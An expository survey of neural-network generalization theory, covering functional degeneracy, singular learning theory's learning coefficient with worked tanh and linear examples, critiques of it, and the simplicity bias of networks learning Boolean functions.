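A trained network seldom has a unit with an output weight of exactly zero, so exact symmetries could miss most of its redundancy. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, therefore counted the directions in parameter space that a trained network needs to keep its performance to within some tolerance. They used the following procedure:

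- Take a trained network and measure how much a small change to its parameters alters its outputs on a sample of inputs, using the average squared difference. The matrix of second derivatives of this quantity is the Fisher matrix for regression with normally distributed noise, up to a constant.
- Sort the matrix's eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions in parameter space, by how strongly they affect the outputs.
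- Start from a reference point, such as all parameters at zero, and restore only the part of the trained parameters that lies along the first k directions.
- Find the smallest k at which the rebuilt network performs well enough.

Matveev and colleagues call this number the behavioral recovery rank. Like the effective dimensionality of Maddox and colleagues, it counts directions of high curvature, but here a direct test shows whether the chosen directions are sufficient.

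To control how complicated the task was, Matveev and colleagues trained "student" networks to imitate a random "teacher" network with ten inputs, ten hidden ReLU units and ten outputs. They repeated the experiment with five different teachers. The students had between 3 and 20 hidden units, and each learned from 2,048 noiseless examples. Each hidden unit in a student has 21 parameters: ten input weights, a bias and ten output weights.

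Each extra unit added 10.8 directions to the recovery rank, about half of its parameters, while the student was narrower than the teacher, but only 1.7 once the student was at least as wide. Rescaling can account for just one redundant direction per unit, so nearly all of the difference comes from directions that have a small but nonzero effect on the function. Matveev and colleagues estimated from the data that the slowdown began at a width of 9.5, with a 90% interval from 8.6 to 11.3. This fits the hand-counted example, in which units beyond those needed to represent the function add almost no relevant directions.

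The slowdown depends on how much accuracy the rebuilt network is allowed to lose. When it had to be almost as accurate as the trained one, the recovery rank kept growing with width, because many directions with small effects began to matter. A count of the parameters a network "really" uses is therefore incomplete without the required accuracy.

Matveev and colleagues did not find the same redundancy by pruning, which deletes parameters from a trained network. They tried deleting the smallest weights, the weights with the lowest estimated effect on the output, and whole units one at a time. With all three methods, the number of parameters they had to keep continued to grow after the student became wider than the teacher. They conclude that the redundant directions combine many parameters and do not line up with individual weights or units.

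This can happen when two units are identical. If each has an output weight of ½, neither is small and deleting either one halves the output, although the network needs only one of them. The deletion is harmless if the other unit's output weight rises to 1 at the same time. Matveev and colleagues tested this compensation by recalculating the best output weights after each deletion. The number of parameters left after deleting whole units then stopped growing with the student's width, but deleting individual weights still left more parameters in wider students. Much of the apparent failure of unit pruning therefore came from not adjusting the remaining weights.

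The result was different on MNIST, where Matveev and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of equal width, from 32 to 160 units each (26,506 to 152,970 parameters). The recovery rank stayed well below the parameter count but grew roughly in proportion to it, with no sign of levelling off. On this evidence, the parameter count overestimates the number of relevant directions but correctly predicts how that number changes with width.

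Matveev and colleagues suggest that the MNIST networks may still be too narrow for the task, like the students that were narrower than their teachers. The test accuracies give this little support, as they rose only from 95.3% at width 32 to 96.7% at width 64 and 96.9% at width 160. Each width also had only one training run, and the rebuilt networks never had to reach more than 92% accuracy, about what a linear classifier achieves.

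The measure itself may be partly responsible. Rescaling a ReLU unit can change both the recovery rank and the effective dimensionality without changing the function. Rescaling does not change the functional dimension, but that measure does not distinguish weak effects from strong ones. On MNIST, Matveev and colleagues also used the random starting weights as the reference point instead of zero. When they did the same in the teacher–student experiments, the recovery rank also grew faster in students wider than the teacher, although it still slowed down.

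## A wide tanh network in which 200 parameters count as ten

For the 100-unit tanh network, the ridge around the exact solutions gives only an upper limit on the penalty in Schwarz's criterion. Sumio Watanabe used algebraic geometry to find the exact penalty, and the resulting theory is called singular learning theory. Its measure of complexity is the learning coefficient, λ.

### Complexity as volume

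Let K(w) be the average amount by which the weight setting w predicts new data worse than the true distribution does, measured in log-probability per example. In regression with normally distributed noise of variance 1, K is half the average squared difference between the network's function and the true one. Let V(ε) be the volume of all settings with K below ε, within some bounded region. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ by how fast this volume shrinks as ε gets smaller:

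V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. If m = 1, the logarithm disappears. Three losses show how the formula works, each with two parameters between −1 and 1:

- For w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1, which is d/2.
- For w₁², with w₂ unused, they form a strip of area 4√ε, so λ = ½.
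- For w₁²w₂², they form a cross along the two axes with area 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = ½ and m = 2.

| Tolerance ε | Disc | Strip | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.40 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.040 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.0040 | 0.032 |

Making the tolerance 100 times smaller makes the disc 100 times smaller and the strip 10 times smaller. Two such reductions in a row shrink the cross by factors of 5.9 and then 7.1, and the factor slowly approaches 10 as the tolerance keeps falling. A statistician could delete w₂ from the second loss. In the third, both parameters matter at most settings, so neither can be deleted, yet λ is the same. A network with a single unit, a tanh(bx), has this third kind of loss when the true function is zero, because its output is close to abx when b is small. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, λ is even lower, at ¼.

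Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as about how many more bits of information about the weights it takes to halve the error once the error is small. They prove that a smooth, invertible change of parameters leaves λ the same. Therefore, unlike effective dimensionality, λ doesn't depend on how a ReLU unit's weights are scaled.

### From volume to prediction error

The free energy is minus the logarithm of Schwarz's average, the probability of the data averaged over all the model's settings. With n examples, a setting with error K makes the data less probable than the true distribution does by a factor of roughly e^(nK). Settings with K well above 1/n therefore add almost nothing to the average, while those below 1/n count nearly in full. The average is then roughly the probability under the best settings times V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm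 gives

free energy ≈ n × (loss of the best settings) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and doubling the result gives Schwarz's d log n.

The prediction error follows from the free energy. A Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by how probable each setting is given the data. The probability it assigns to the next example is the average probability of all n + 1 examples divided by that of the first n. Its loss on that example is therefore the increase in free energy from n to n + 1. Apart from the unavoidable noise, this increase averages λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, or about λ/n. For a regular model it is d/(2n), which agrees with the dσ²/n of linear regression because K is half the squared error.

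Different regions of parameter space can have different values of λ, and the lowest value among the exact solutions determines the total for large n. With less data, a region that fits slightly worse can hold most of the probability if its λ is lower. Suppose one region has an excess loss of 0.01 per example and λ = 5, while another fits perfectly and has λ = 15. The first has the lower free energy until 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about 9,100 examples, and then most of the probability moves to the second. Watanabe calls such a jump a phase transition.

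### A network with nothing to learn

Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, used λ to compare two ways of training a wide network with one hidden layer. With one input and one output, the network computes

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a_H tanh(b_H x),

so it has 2H parameters and no biases. The inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The targets are pure noise with variance 1, so the true function is zero. This makes every hidden unit redundant, and all of the error comes from spare parameters that fit noise.

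The first method fixes the hidden weights b at random values and learns only the output weights a. This is linear regression with H features. The features are linearly independent, so the model is regular and the error is H/(2n), or 50/n for 100 units.

In the second method, the network learns all 200 parameters. The regular formula would give an error of 100/n. Aoyagi and Watanabe derived the correct value in 2005:

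λ = (H + ⌊√H⌋² + ⌊√H⌋) / (4⌊√H⌋ + 2),

where ⌊√H⌋ is the square root of H rounded down. For H = 100 this is 210/42 = 5. The error is 5/n, the same as for a regular model with ten parameters. Training twice as many parameters has cut the error to a tenth.

| Hidden units | Parameters | d/2 | λ, hidden weights frozen | λ, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
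| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 |

The redundancy from the previous section explains only part of this. If all the output weights are zero, the 100 hidden weights can take any values. This leaves 100 constrained directions and gives λ = 50, the same as if the hidden weights were frozen. The value of 5 comes from the region around the single point where all the hidden weights are zero too.

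Near that point the units become almost indistinguishable. Since tanh z = z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − …, the network's output is

(Σ ab) x − ⅓ (Σ ab³) x³ + (2/15) (Σ ab⁵) x⁵ − …,

where each sum runs over the hidden units. With n examples, the data can't distinguish the output from zero if each sum is smaller than about 1/√n. Small hidden weights make the later sums tiny without any help from the output weights. If every hidden weight is about n^(−t) in size, the kth sum is already about n^(−(2k−1)t). The volume of suitable settings then depends on two costs:

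- Keeping 100 hidden weights that small reduces the volume by a factor of n^(100t).
- Bringing the kth sum down to n^(−1/2) reduces it by a further n^(½ − (2k−1)t), if that exponent is positive.

The best choice of t is 1/40, which makes the first exponent 2.5. Ten of the sums still need to be reduced, and their exponents also add up to 2.5, so the total, λ, is 5.

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, reduces this kind of calculation to counting. Each power of x in the series for tanh uses up as many spare hidden weights as its exponent (1, 3, 5 and so on). Here there are 100 spare weights, and the first ten powers use all of them, since 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100. The number of powers counted is 2λ, which is therefore 10. If the weights run out partway through a power, that power counts as a fraction.

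The Hessian of the error has rank 0 at the point where all 200 weights are zero. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that the Hessian's rank at any minimum of the error is at most 2λ, so the gap between the rank and 2λ is as large as it can be for this λ. Counting curved directions gives zero parameters, but the error is that of a model with ten.

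### More inputs and harder targets

Watanabe's larger example has 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, and so two million weights. When the hidden weights are frozen and only the million output weights are trained, the error is about 500,000/n. When all the weights are trained, the error is at most about 13,737/n, so the two million weights produce no more error than 27,474 regular parameters would.

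No exact value of λ is available at this size. For M inputs and N outputs, Watanabe proves an upper bound of

α(M) × H^(M/(M+1)) × N^(1/(M+1)),

where α(100) is about 1.44. The error with frozen weights is proportional to the number of outputs, while the bound hardly depends on it, so the bound is most useful when there are many outputs. It doesn't help when there is one output and many inputs. With 100 inputs, one output and 10,000 hidden units, the bound is about 13,100, but freezing the hidden weights gives only 5,000.

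Even then, training the hidden weights can't raise λ above 5,000. Watanabe shows that, for any true function and any number of examples n, averaging over the hidden weights never gives a higher expected free energy than drawing them at random and freezing them. This doesn't guarantee a lower prediction error at every n, because the error depends on how fast the free energy grows with n.

The zero function is the most favourable target possible. Kurumadani's formula also covers targets that need some of the hidden units, and for tanh networks with one input it agrees with known exact values. Each unit that the target needs counts as its full two parameters, and only the spare units count for less. The table applies the formula to the network with 100 units and 200 parameters. The middle column gives the number of constrained directions when the spare units have zero output weight and nonzero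 hidden weights.

| Units the target needs | Constrained directions | Effective parameters, 2λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 101 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 110 | 29.5 |
| 50 | 150 | 107.1 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 |

With only a few spare units, λ is lowest where they duplicate a working unit. For example, if the two-unit network from the previous section has no biases and the target is tanh(x), 2λ is 3 around a typical solution with one silent unit, but 2.5 where both units have the same input weight.

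### How much data the formulas need

Watanabe assumes that n is much larger than H, but the contrast between 50/n and 5/n appears only with far more data than that suggests. The calculation for 100 units relied on hidden weights that shrink like n^(−1/40), so halving them takes 2⁴⁰ times as many examples, or about a trillion times as many. In the bound for the larger network, the exponent is about −1/74, and halving the weights takes around 10²² times as many examples.

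The formula for frozen weights has a similar problem. In Watanabe's derivation, each of the H directions in the space of output weights adds ½ν/(nν + 1) to the error, where ν measures how strongly the output varies in that direction. This is close to 1/(2n) only if n is much larger than 1/ν. With one input, 100 random tanh curves look so alike that, for typical hidden weights, fewer than ten directions have a ν above one in a million. At a million examples, the error with frozen weights is below 5/n, while the formula gives 50/n. The tenfold advantage holds in the limit, but no experiment with one input could show it. With 100 inputs, random units are much less alike, so the formula becomes accurate at a much smaller n.

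The λ/n formula also requires Bayesian averaging. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) explain that a learner using only the most probable setting has an error of C/n, where C equals λ in a regular model but is generally larger in a singular one. They tested this on small networks by training all the weights, then replacing the last two layers with an average over settings sampled according to their probability. In the four designs they tried, averaging reduced the fitted error coefficient from 10.7 to 9.7, from 5.3 to 3.1, from 2.0 to 0.8 and from 1.4 to 1.3. When they instead approximated the probabilities by a bell curve around the trained weights, as the classical theory does, the coefficients were above 1,000, even with the approximation applied only to the last layer.

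Muta and Imaizumi state that the theoretical support for λ has so far been limited to the Bayesian setting, and that its link to the error of ordinarily trained networks was only empirical. They take a step beyond this by bounding a covering number, which is how many functions it takes to come within a distance τ of every function in a set. Classical bounds on generalization error often use covering numbers that grow exponentially with the parameter count. For the functions near an exact solution, they prove a bound of

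(1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ),

where C and ρ are constants and τ must be larger than ρ. The parameter count does not appear in the exponent. The result applies only close to a setting that already gives the true function, so it does not show that training will end up there.

### Networks with known values of λ

Finding λ exactly usually takes a separate algebraic geometry calculation for each type of model. The most complete results are for deep linear networks, which have no activation function and so just multiply matrices. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives the formula for any number of layers and any widths. The following values are for networks without biases and with 100 units in every layer.

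| Weight matrices | Parameters | λ, zero target | λ, full-rank target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 3,750 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2,750 | 5,000 |

All three networks can express the same functions, the linear maps from 100 inputs to 100 outputs. Adding layers multiplies the parameter count by ten. This nearly halves λ when the target is zero, but doesn't change λ when the target is a matrix of full rank, which uses every dimension.

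For tanh networks with one hidden layer and one input, λ is known exactly. For more inputs, researchers mostly have upper bounds, which Kurumadani extends to other smooth activation functions such as swish. These bounds can be loose. For the two-matrix linear network with a zero target, Kurumadani's bound is 5,000, while the exact value is 3,750. Aoyagi also treats networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and extends the results to softmax, the function classifiers use to turn outputs into probabilities. Outside neural networks, researchers have exact values or bounds for mixture models, factor analysis and restricted Boltzmann machines, among others.

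*Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) studies a common method for adapting a large trained network to a new task, which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two narrow matrices to a layer. If every relevant change to that layer affects the network's outputs on the data, λ is the same as for a two-matrix linear network. Otherwise λ also depends on the frozen network, so the size of the added matrices alone doesn't determine it. The analysis assumes the network's outputs are almost linear in the changes to the layer.

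In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) present the first algorithm that calculates λ exactly for any polynomial error function of two parameters. They apply it to networks that use powers as activation functions and the same weights in every layer, and find that λ can fall as layers are added.

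For most deep networks, including language models, researchers have to estimate λ. Lau and colleagues randomly sample weights near a trained setting, favoring those with low loss, and measure how much the loss rises on average. Their estimates agreed well with the exact values for linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. On ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated λ and raised test accuracy. This supports a link between λ and ordinary training, although nobody knows the true λ of those networks. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that the random sampling isn't guaranteed to cover the region properly.

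An early experiment by Murfet and colleagues shows why such checks matter. They estimated λ for a ReLU network with two inputs, five hidden units and 21 parameters. For targets that needed three, four and five of the units, they got 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56 respectively. They took the rise as evidence that more complicated targets have a higher λ, but the differences are about as large as the spread between runs. The values also look far too low. A target that needs all five units constrains 16 directions, since each unit has one free scale, so λ should be at least 8 by Muta and Imaizumi's inequality. The exact formulas support the prediction that λ rises with the complexity of the target better than this experiment does.

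### What λ leaves unexplained

Joar Skalse argued in 2023 that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. Skalse accepted the theorems but disputed how people interpreted them. A low λ for a function means that many parameter settings come close to producing it. This helps generalization only if the functions with many such settings are the ones that occur in real data, which the theorems do not prove.

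Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree 4:

θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

Suppose the only example is the point (1, 1). The constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both fit it, and most people would consider the constant simpler. Skalse argued that the model is biased toward x⁴ because x⁴ has the lower λ. The constant term's coefficient is a product of five parameters, which can be close to zero in more ways than the single parameter that multiplies x⁴, so the constant term is easier to switch off.

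The preference is real, but it comes from the multiplicity rather than λ. Ferry and colleagues give a rule for combining the learning coefficients of separate parts of a model. If we apply it to the parameter settings near each function, every coefficient contributes ½ whether or not it is zero, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. The multiplicity is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so the volume near x⁴ is larger by a factor that grows like (log 1/ε)⁴.

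Lau and colleagues, replying to Skalse in an appendix, construct a clearer case. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. λ is ½ at w = 1, where the model computes the simple function, and 1/16 at w = 0, where it computes the lookup table. If the squared difference between f₁ and f₂ averages 1 and the tolerance for squared error is one millionth, 42% of the settings of w match the lookup table within that tolerance and about 0.01% match the simple function.

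They conclude that λ measures how complex a function is for a particular model to implement, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the function itself. They agree with Skalse that a preference for low λ cannot by itself explain why networks favour simple functions, since that would be circular. But they consider their own example contrived. In a real network, they suggest, the weights act more like the source code of a program than like a dial between two ready-made functions, so low λ and short descriptions may tend to go together. They leave this question to future research. Skalse also thinks the two probably go together in neural networks, but objects that this is an extra assumption and that most of the explanation depends on it.

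Supporters of the theory have responded by separating two questions. The first is how any model with more parameters than examples can generalize, when Schwarz's criterion seems to rule it out. They think λ nearly settles this, and Skalse doesn't dispute it. The second is why neural networks in particular do well on natural data, and they concede that the theory is far from explaining this. It does narrow the question to why λ is low for such networks on such data. Kurumadani's formula gives part of an answer for tanh networks, where λ is low if a few units are enough for the target, but whether natural targets are like that is an empirical question.

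Skalse also criticized the reliance on unlimited data, because VC theory already explains generalization when examples are plentiful, and the puzzle is why networks generalize from so few. Supporters reply that only experiments can show whether the formulas are useful at realistic sample sizes, and that results on small networks have been encouraging. They can also add that λ, unlike the VC dimension, gives a rate for a particular target. For the tanh network with one input, however, the figures above support Skalse's criticism.

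Another objection is that the theory assumes the error is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. This assumption can fail for ReLU networks. Skalse compares the smooth loss w₁²w₂² with min(|w₁|, |w₂|), which is also zero along both axes but has sharp creases. The central square with |w₁| and |w₂| below 0.1 contains a tenth of the length of the axes. For the smooth loss, it holds 42% of the settings with loss below 10⁻⁶, and this share approaches 100% as the tolerance shrinks, though it reaches 90% only at a tolerance of about 10⁻³⁹. For the creased loss, the share stays at about 10%, so low-loss settings don't concentrate near the crossing. Skalse doesn't regard ReLU units as a serious problem in themselves, because smooth functions can approximate them closely, but thinks that combining them with unlimited data is a serious problem.

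Critics of the theory often object that gradient descent differs from Bayesian averaging. Skalse, also a critic, thinks this difference matters little, because experiments suggest that gradient descent finds a given function about as often as Bayesian sampling would. Some of the theory's supporters consider the difference more serious than Skalse does, and Murfet and colleagues list it among the open problems. Skalse proposes studying the parameter–function map directly to find out which functions a given architecture produces most often when its weights are random.

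## Boolean functions: one architecture, two learners

Skalse proposed finding out which functions an architecture produces most often when its weights are random. This is easiest for a problem with few possible inputs. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) chose Boolean functions, which take a row of 0s and 1s and return a single 0 or 1. They also weakened a network's preference for simple functions without changing its architecture, which let them compare two learners with the same parameter count.

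Seven Boolean inputs can form 2⁷ = 128 rows, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. In the main experiment, the network trained on 64 randomly chosen rows and then predicted the answers for the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions (2⁶⁴) agree with the training answers, one for each possible set of answers for the other 64 rows.

The network has ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units and classifies an input as 1 if the output is positive and 0 otherwise. The first hidden layer has 7 × 40 + 40 = 320 parameters, the other nine have 40 × 40 + 40 = 1,640 each, and the output unit has 41. The total is 15,121, or 236 per training example. A network of this size can express all 2¹²⁸ functions, so its VC dimension on these inputs is 128, the maximum. The parameter count and VC dimension stay the same throughout the experiment.

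### The chance of each function

The prior P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. It measures how much of the parameter space maps to f, counting likelier weight settings more heavily.

Even a single threshold unit has a very uneven prior. With seven weights and no bias, it answers 0 to every row only when none of its weights is positive. This happens once in 128 draws if each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, but would happen once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ draws if all functions were equally likely. An earlier theorem, which Mingard and colleagues recount, generalizes this by showing that the number of 1s among the unit's answers is equally likely to take any of its possible values. Far more functions have about 64 ones than have only a few, so each lopsided function gets a much larger share of the probability.

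For the ten-layer network, Mingard and colleagues drew 10⁸ random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. With the usual spread of weights, the rth most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r). The most common function therefore made up about 1% of draws, and the thousandth most common appeared about once in 89,000 draws. If all functions had been equally likely, 10⁸ draws would almost certainly not have produced the same function twice.

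### Why frequent functions have short descriptions

The functions at the top of the list are simple. Since no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, Mingard and colleagues estimated it with a version of Lempel–Ziv compression. They wrote each function's 128 answers as a string, ordered by the binary value of the inputs, and split the string into patterns that had not occurred before. The complexity K is log₂ 128 = 7 times the number of patterns, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. For example, the function that returns its last input gives the string 010101…, which splits into 0, 1 and one long repetition, so K = 21. A string of identical answers gets the minimum, 7.

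In the ReLU networks of earlier work, and again here, the prior obeyed a bound of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f. The bound was inspired by the coding theorem of algorithmic information theory, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974. Suppose a universal computer reads coin tosses as its program. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so an object whose shortest program has K bits appears with probability at least 2^(−K). Levin proved that it appears at most a constant factor more often than that.

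Levin's proof of the upper limit depends on the distribution being uncomputable, so it doesn't apply to neural networks, but a simpler argument does. A fixed program can calculate P(f) for every function and give each one a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The program and the codeword together describe f, so K(f) is at most log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant. Rearranging gives the bound with a = 1. The constant includes the length of a program that describes the network. That length could be large compared with 128 bits, so theory alone doesn't guarantee that the bound is informative for functions this small.

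Louis (2025) points out in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* that the bound also does not force a network to prefer simple functions. It would still hold if every function had probability 2⁻¹²⁸, because no function needs many more than 128 bits to describe. The strength of the preference therefore has to be measured.

### Turning the bias down

Earlier studies had found the same preference for simplicity in ordinary networks, but they could not vary it much, so they could not show that it caused good generalization. Mingard and colleagues could vary this preference in networks with tanh units by changing σw, which sets the spread of the initial weights. In the 40-unit layers, these weights have a standard deviation of about 0.16 at σw = 1 and 1.26 at σw = 8.

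When σw is well above 1, each layer amplifies small differences between inputs. After enough layers, two rows that differ in one place produce almost unrelated signals, which physicists call chaos. Mingard and colleagues show that in the limit of infinite width, depth and weight scale, each row's answer becomes an independent fair coin toss, so all functions are equally likely. At σw = 8, the network is only partway to this limit. No function appeared twice in 10⁸ draws, but by extrapolation the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one.

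Mingard and colleagues trained both versions with a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps using a few examples at a time. They stopped training once a network got all 64 training rows right, and repeated this from 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, the network with σw = 8 made far more errors on the unseen rows than the one with σw = 1. On very complex targets, both did poorly. For comparison, a learner that picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the data did no better than guessing.

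The two networks also made different kinds of mistakes. With σw = 1, the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the target, whereas with σw = 8, training usually ended at more complex functions. Parameter count and VC dimension cannot explain either result, because they are identical for both networks.

ReLU networks are a useful control because σw hardly affects their prior, even with biases. Without biases, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the output by a positive number, so the network's classifications don't change. When Mingard and colleagues trained ReLU networks with the same loss function, σw also had little effect on generalization.

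### A bias that must match the number of functions

Even a preference of 10²⁵ to 1 for a simple function over a complex one is not enough to make simple functions dominate, because complex functions are so numerous. About 2^K functions have complexity K, so each extra bit doubles their number. If the probability of each function, P(f), falls as 2^(−K), it cancels this growth, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution of this kind at σw = 1, while at σw = 8 almost all the probability was on complex functions.

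A rough calculation shows how much the strength of the bias matters. Suppose that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK), that complexity runs from 0 to 128 bits, and that a wrong function has an even chance of matching each training answer. After m examples, the wrong functions that still fit have a total weight of about 2^((1 − α) × 128 − m), while the target has a weight of 2^(−αK). The target therefore outweighs them once m exceeds

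αK + (1 − α) × 128,

leaving out a correction of at most about seven examples.

| α | Probability of the simplest function relative to one of the most complex | Total probability of the most complex functions relative to the simplest | Examples needed for a 20-bit target | Examples needed for a 100-bit target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 5 × 10³⁴ | 7,000 | 31 | 103 |
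| 0.65 | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10¹³ | 58 | 110 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 128 | 128 |

The row for α = 1 resembles the network with σw = 1, and the row for α = 0.65 matches the extrapolated figure for σw = 8. The last row describes the learner with no bias, which has to see every answer. The last column shows why a strong bias loses nearly all its advantage when the target is complex.

Mingard and colleagues warn in their discussion that a bias even slightly weaker than 2^(−K) probably leads to severe overfitting. In this calculation, with seven inputs, α = 0.9 requires only about 11 more examples than α = 1. But the term (1 − α) × 128 grows with the number of possible rows, regardless of the target. With 20 inputs there are about a million rows, and learning a 20-bit target would require more than 100,000 examples at α = 0.9, compared with a few dozen at α = 1.

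Fink (2026), in *Why AI works*, found a similar cancellation in a model with no weights. Each unit is a logic function chosen at random, and each layer has as many units as there are inputs. With two inputs, a single random function outputs 0 for every row of the truth table with probability 1/16, or 6%. Adding one layer below it raises this to 17%, and a second layer raises it to 25%. The probability of "exactly one input is 1" falls from 6% to 4% and then 3%. Once two rows produce the same signals at some layer, they produce the same signals at every later layer, so depth tends to remove distinctions. With more inputs and enough layers, the distribution over complexity becomes almost flat, apart from the two constant functions, which eventually dominate.

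Fink's measure of simplicity is crude because it depends only on the number of 1s among the answers, so 010101… counts as highly complex. Fink's model also can't fully explain the bias in tanh networks, where extra layers weaken it if σw is large. The layers in Fink's model pass on only a few bits, so rows easily become identical, while a layer of 40 units with large weights keeps them distinct.

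### Capping the complexity

The classical remedy for overfitting is to shrink the model class. To compare this with a built-in bias, Mingard and colleagues set a maximum complexity for each learner and discarded every function above it. With 100 training rows, 2²⁸ (about 268 million) functions fit the training data, few enough to check every one.

When the cap was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training data. All of them did best when the cap equalled the target's complexity. Raising the cap further made the unbiased learner steadily worse, as the classical bound for a class of 2^K functions predicts. With 100 examples and 99% confidence, that bound limits the error to 17% for a cap of 20 bits, but only to 52% for a cap of 100 bits, which is worse than guessing.

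Raising the cap barely affected the network with σw = 1, because it rarely learned the complex functions that became available. In 10,000 samples, it found no solutions with a complexity above about 70, while the network with σw = 8 found none below about 70. A strong enough bias toward simple functions therefore has the same effect as a small model class, without requiring anyone to know the target's complexity in advance.

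### Other measures, other targets, larger networks

The Lempel–Ziv estimate has flaws. It gives some 128-bit strings a complexity of up to 179, although copying out such a string takes only about 128 bits. It also depends on the order of the rows, and a complicated order would make simple functions look complex. Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other measures, the balance of 0s and 1s and the length of a logical formula for the function. The details changed, but the network still produced functions much more like random ones at σw = 8 than at σw = 1.

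The list of most common functions provides a check that needs no complexity measure. If functions are ranked by simplicity, those with complexity K have a rank r of around 2^K, so a probability proportional to 1/r is also proportional to 2^(−K). But 10⁸ draws can only confirm the 1/r pattern for roughly the first million of the 3.4 × 10³⁸ functions. The claim that the bias exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions with complexity therefore rests mainly on the flat distribution over estimated complexity, and the estimate is least reliable for complex functions.

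A preference for simplicity cannot help on every target. Averaged over all 2¹²⁸ targets, any learner gets half the unseen answers right, because among targets with the same training answers, each unseen answer is 1 for half of them. A learner that does better than this on simple functions must do worse on others. Mingard and colleagues found that with five inputs and 16 training rows, the network with σw = 1 did worse than guessing on parity, which depends on whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even. Changing any single input changes the parity, so a learner that gives similar rows similar answers will often be wrong. With seven inputs and 100 training rows, the network did learn parity.

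The loss on each complex target can be small, because half of all functions have the maximum complexity under an ideal measure. Simplicity is also only one of many restrictions that would help. If a learner knew that the target had exactly 32 ones, it could rule out all but about one in a few hundred million functions, and many of the remaining ones would be complex. A bias toward simplicity is useful because the functions people want networks to learn tend to be simple, which is a fact about the data rather than the network.

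On images, Mingard and colleagues could only test the direction of the effect. They trained tanh networks with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error rose with σw and depth. When they replaced a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels with random ones, which makes the target more complex, the difference between the networks shrank, as it had for Boolean functions. They could not calculate the probability of individual functions, so they estimated complexity from how often a small change to an image changed its predicted class.

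### Parameter volume and program length

The coding argument guarantees that a function with a large share of parameter space has a fairly short description, but a function with a short description can still be rare. With five inputs, the function that outputs 1 when the last two inputs are equal is the string 1001 repeated eight times, yet it never appeared in 10⁸ draws. Mingard and colleagues argue that such exceptions have little total probability, because the weight settings that produce them must be unusually simple, and most settings are not.

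The same gap came up in the dispute over the learning coefficient λ, where Lau and colleagues left open whether a low λ and a short description go together. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, proved a connection for Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. A machine's program is a table that specifies, for each combination of symbol and internal state, which symbol to write, which state to enter and which way to move. Clift and colleagues replaced each of these choices with adjustable probabilities, so a program became a point in a continuous parameter space.

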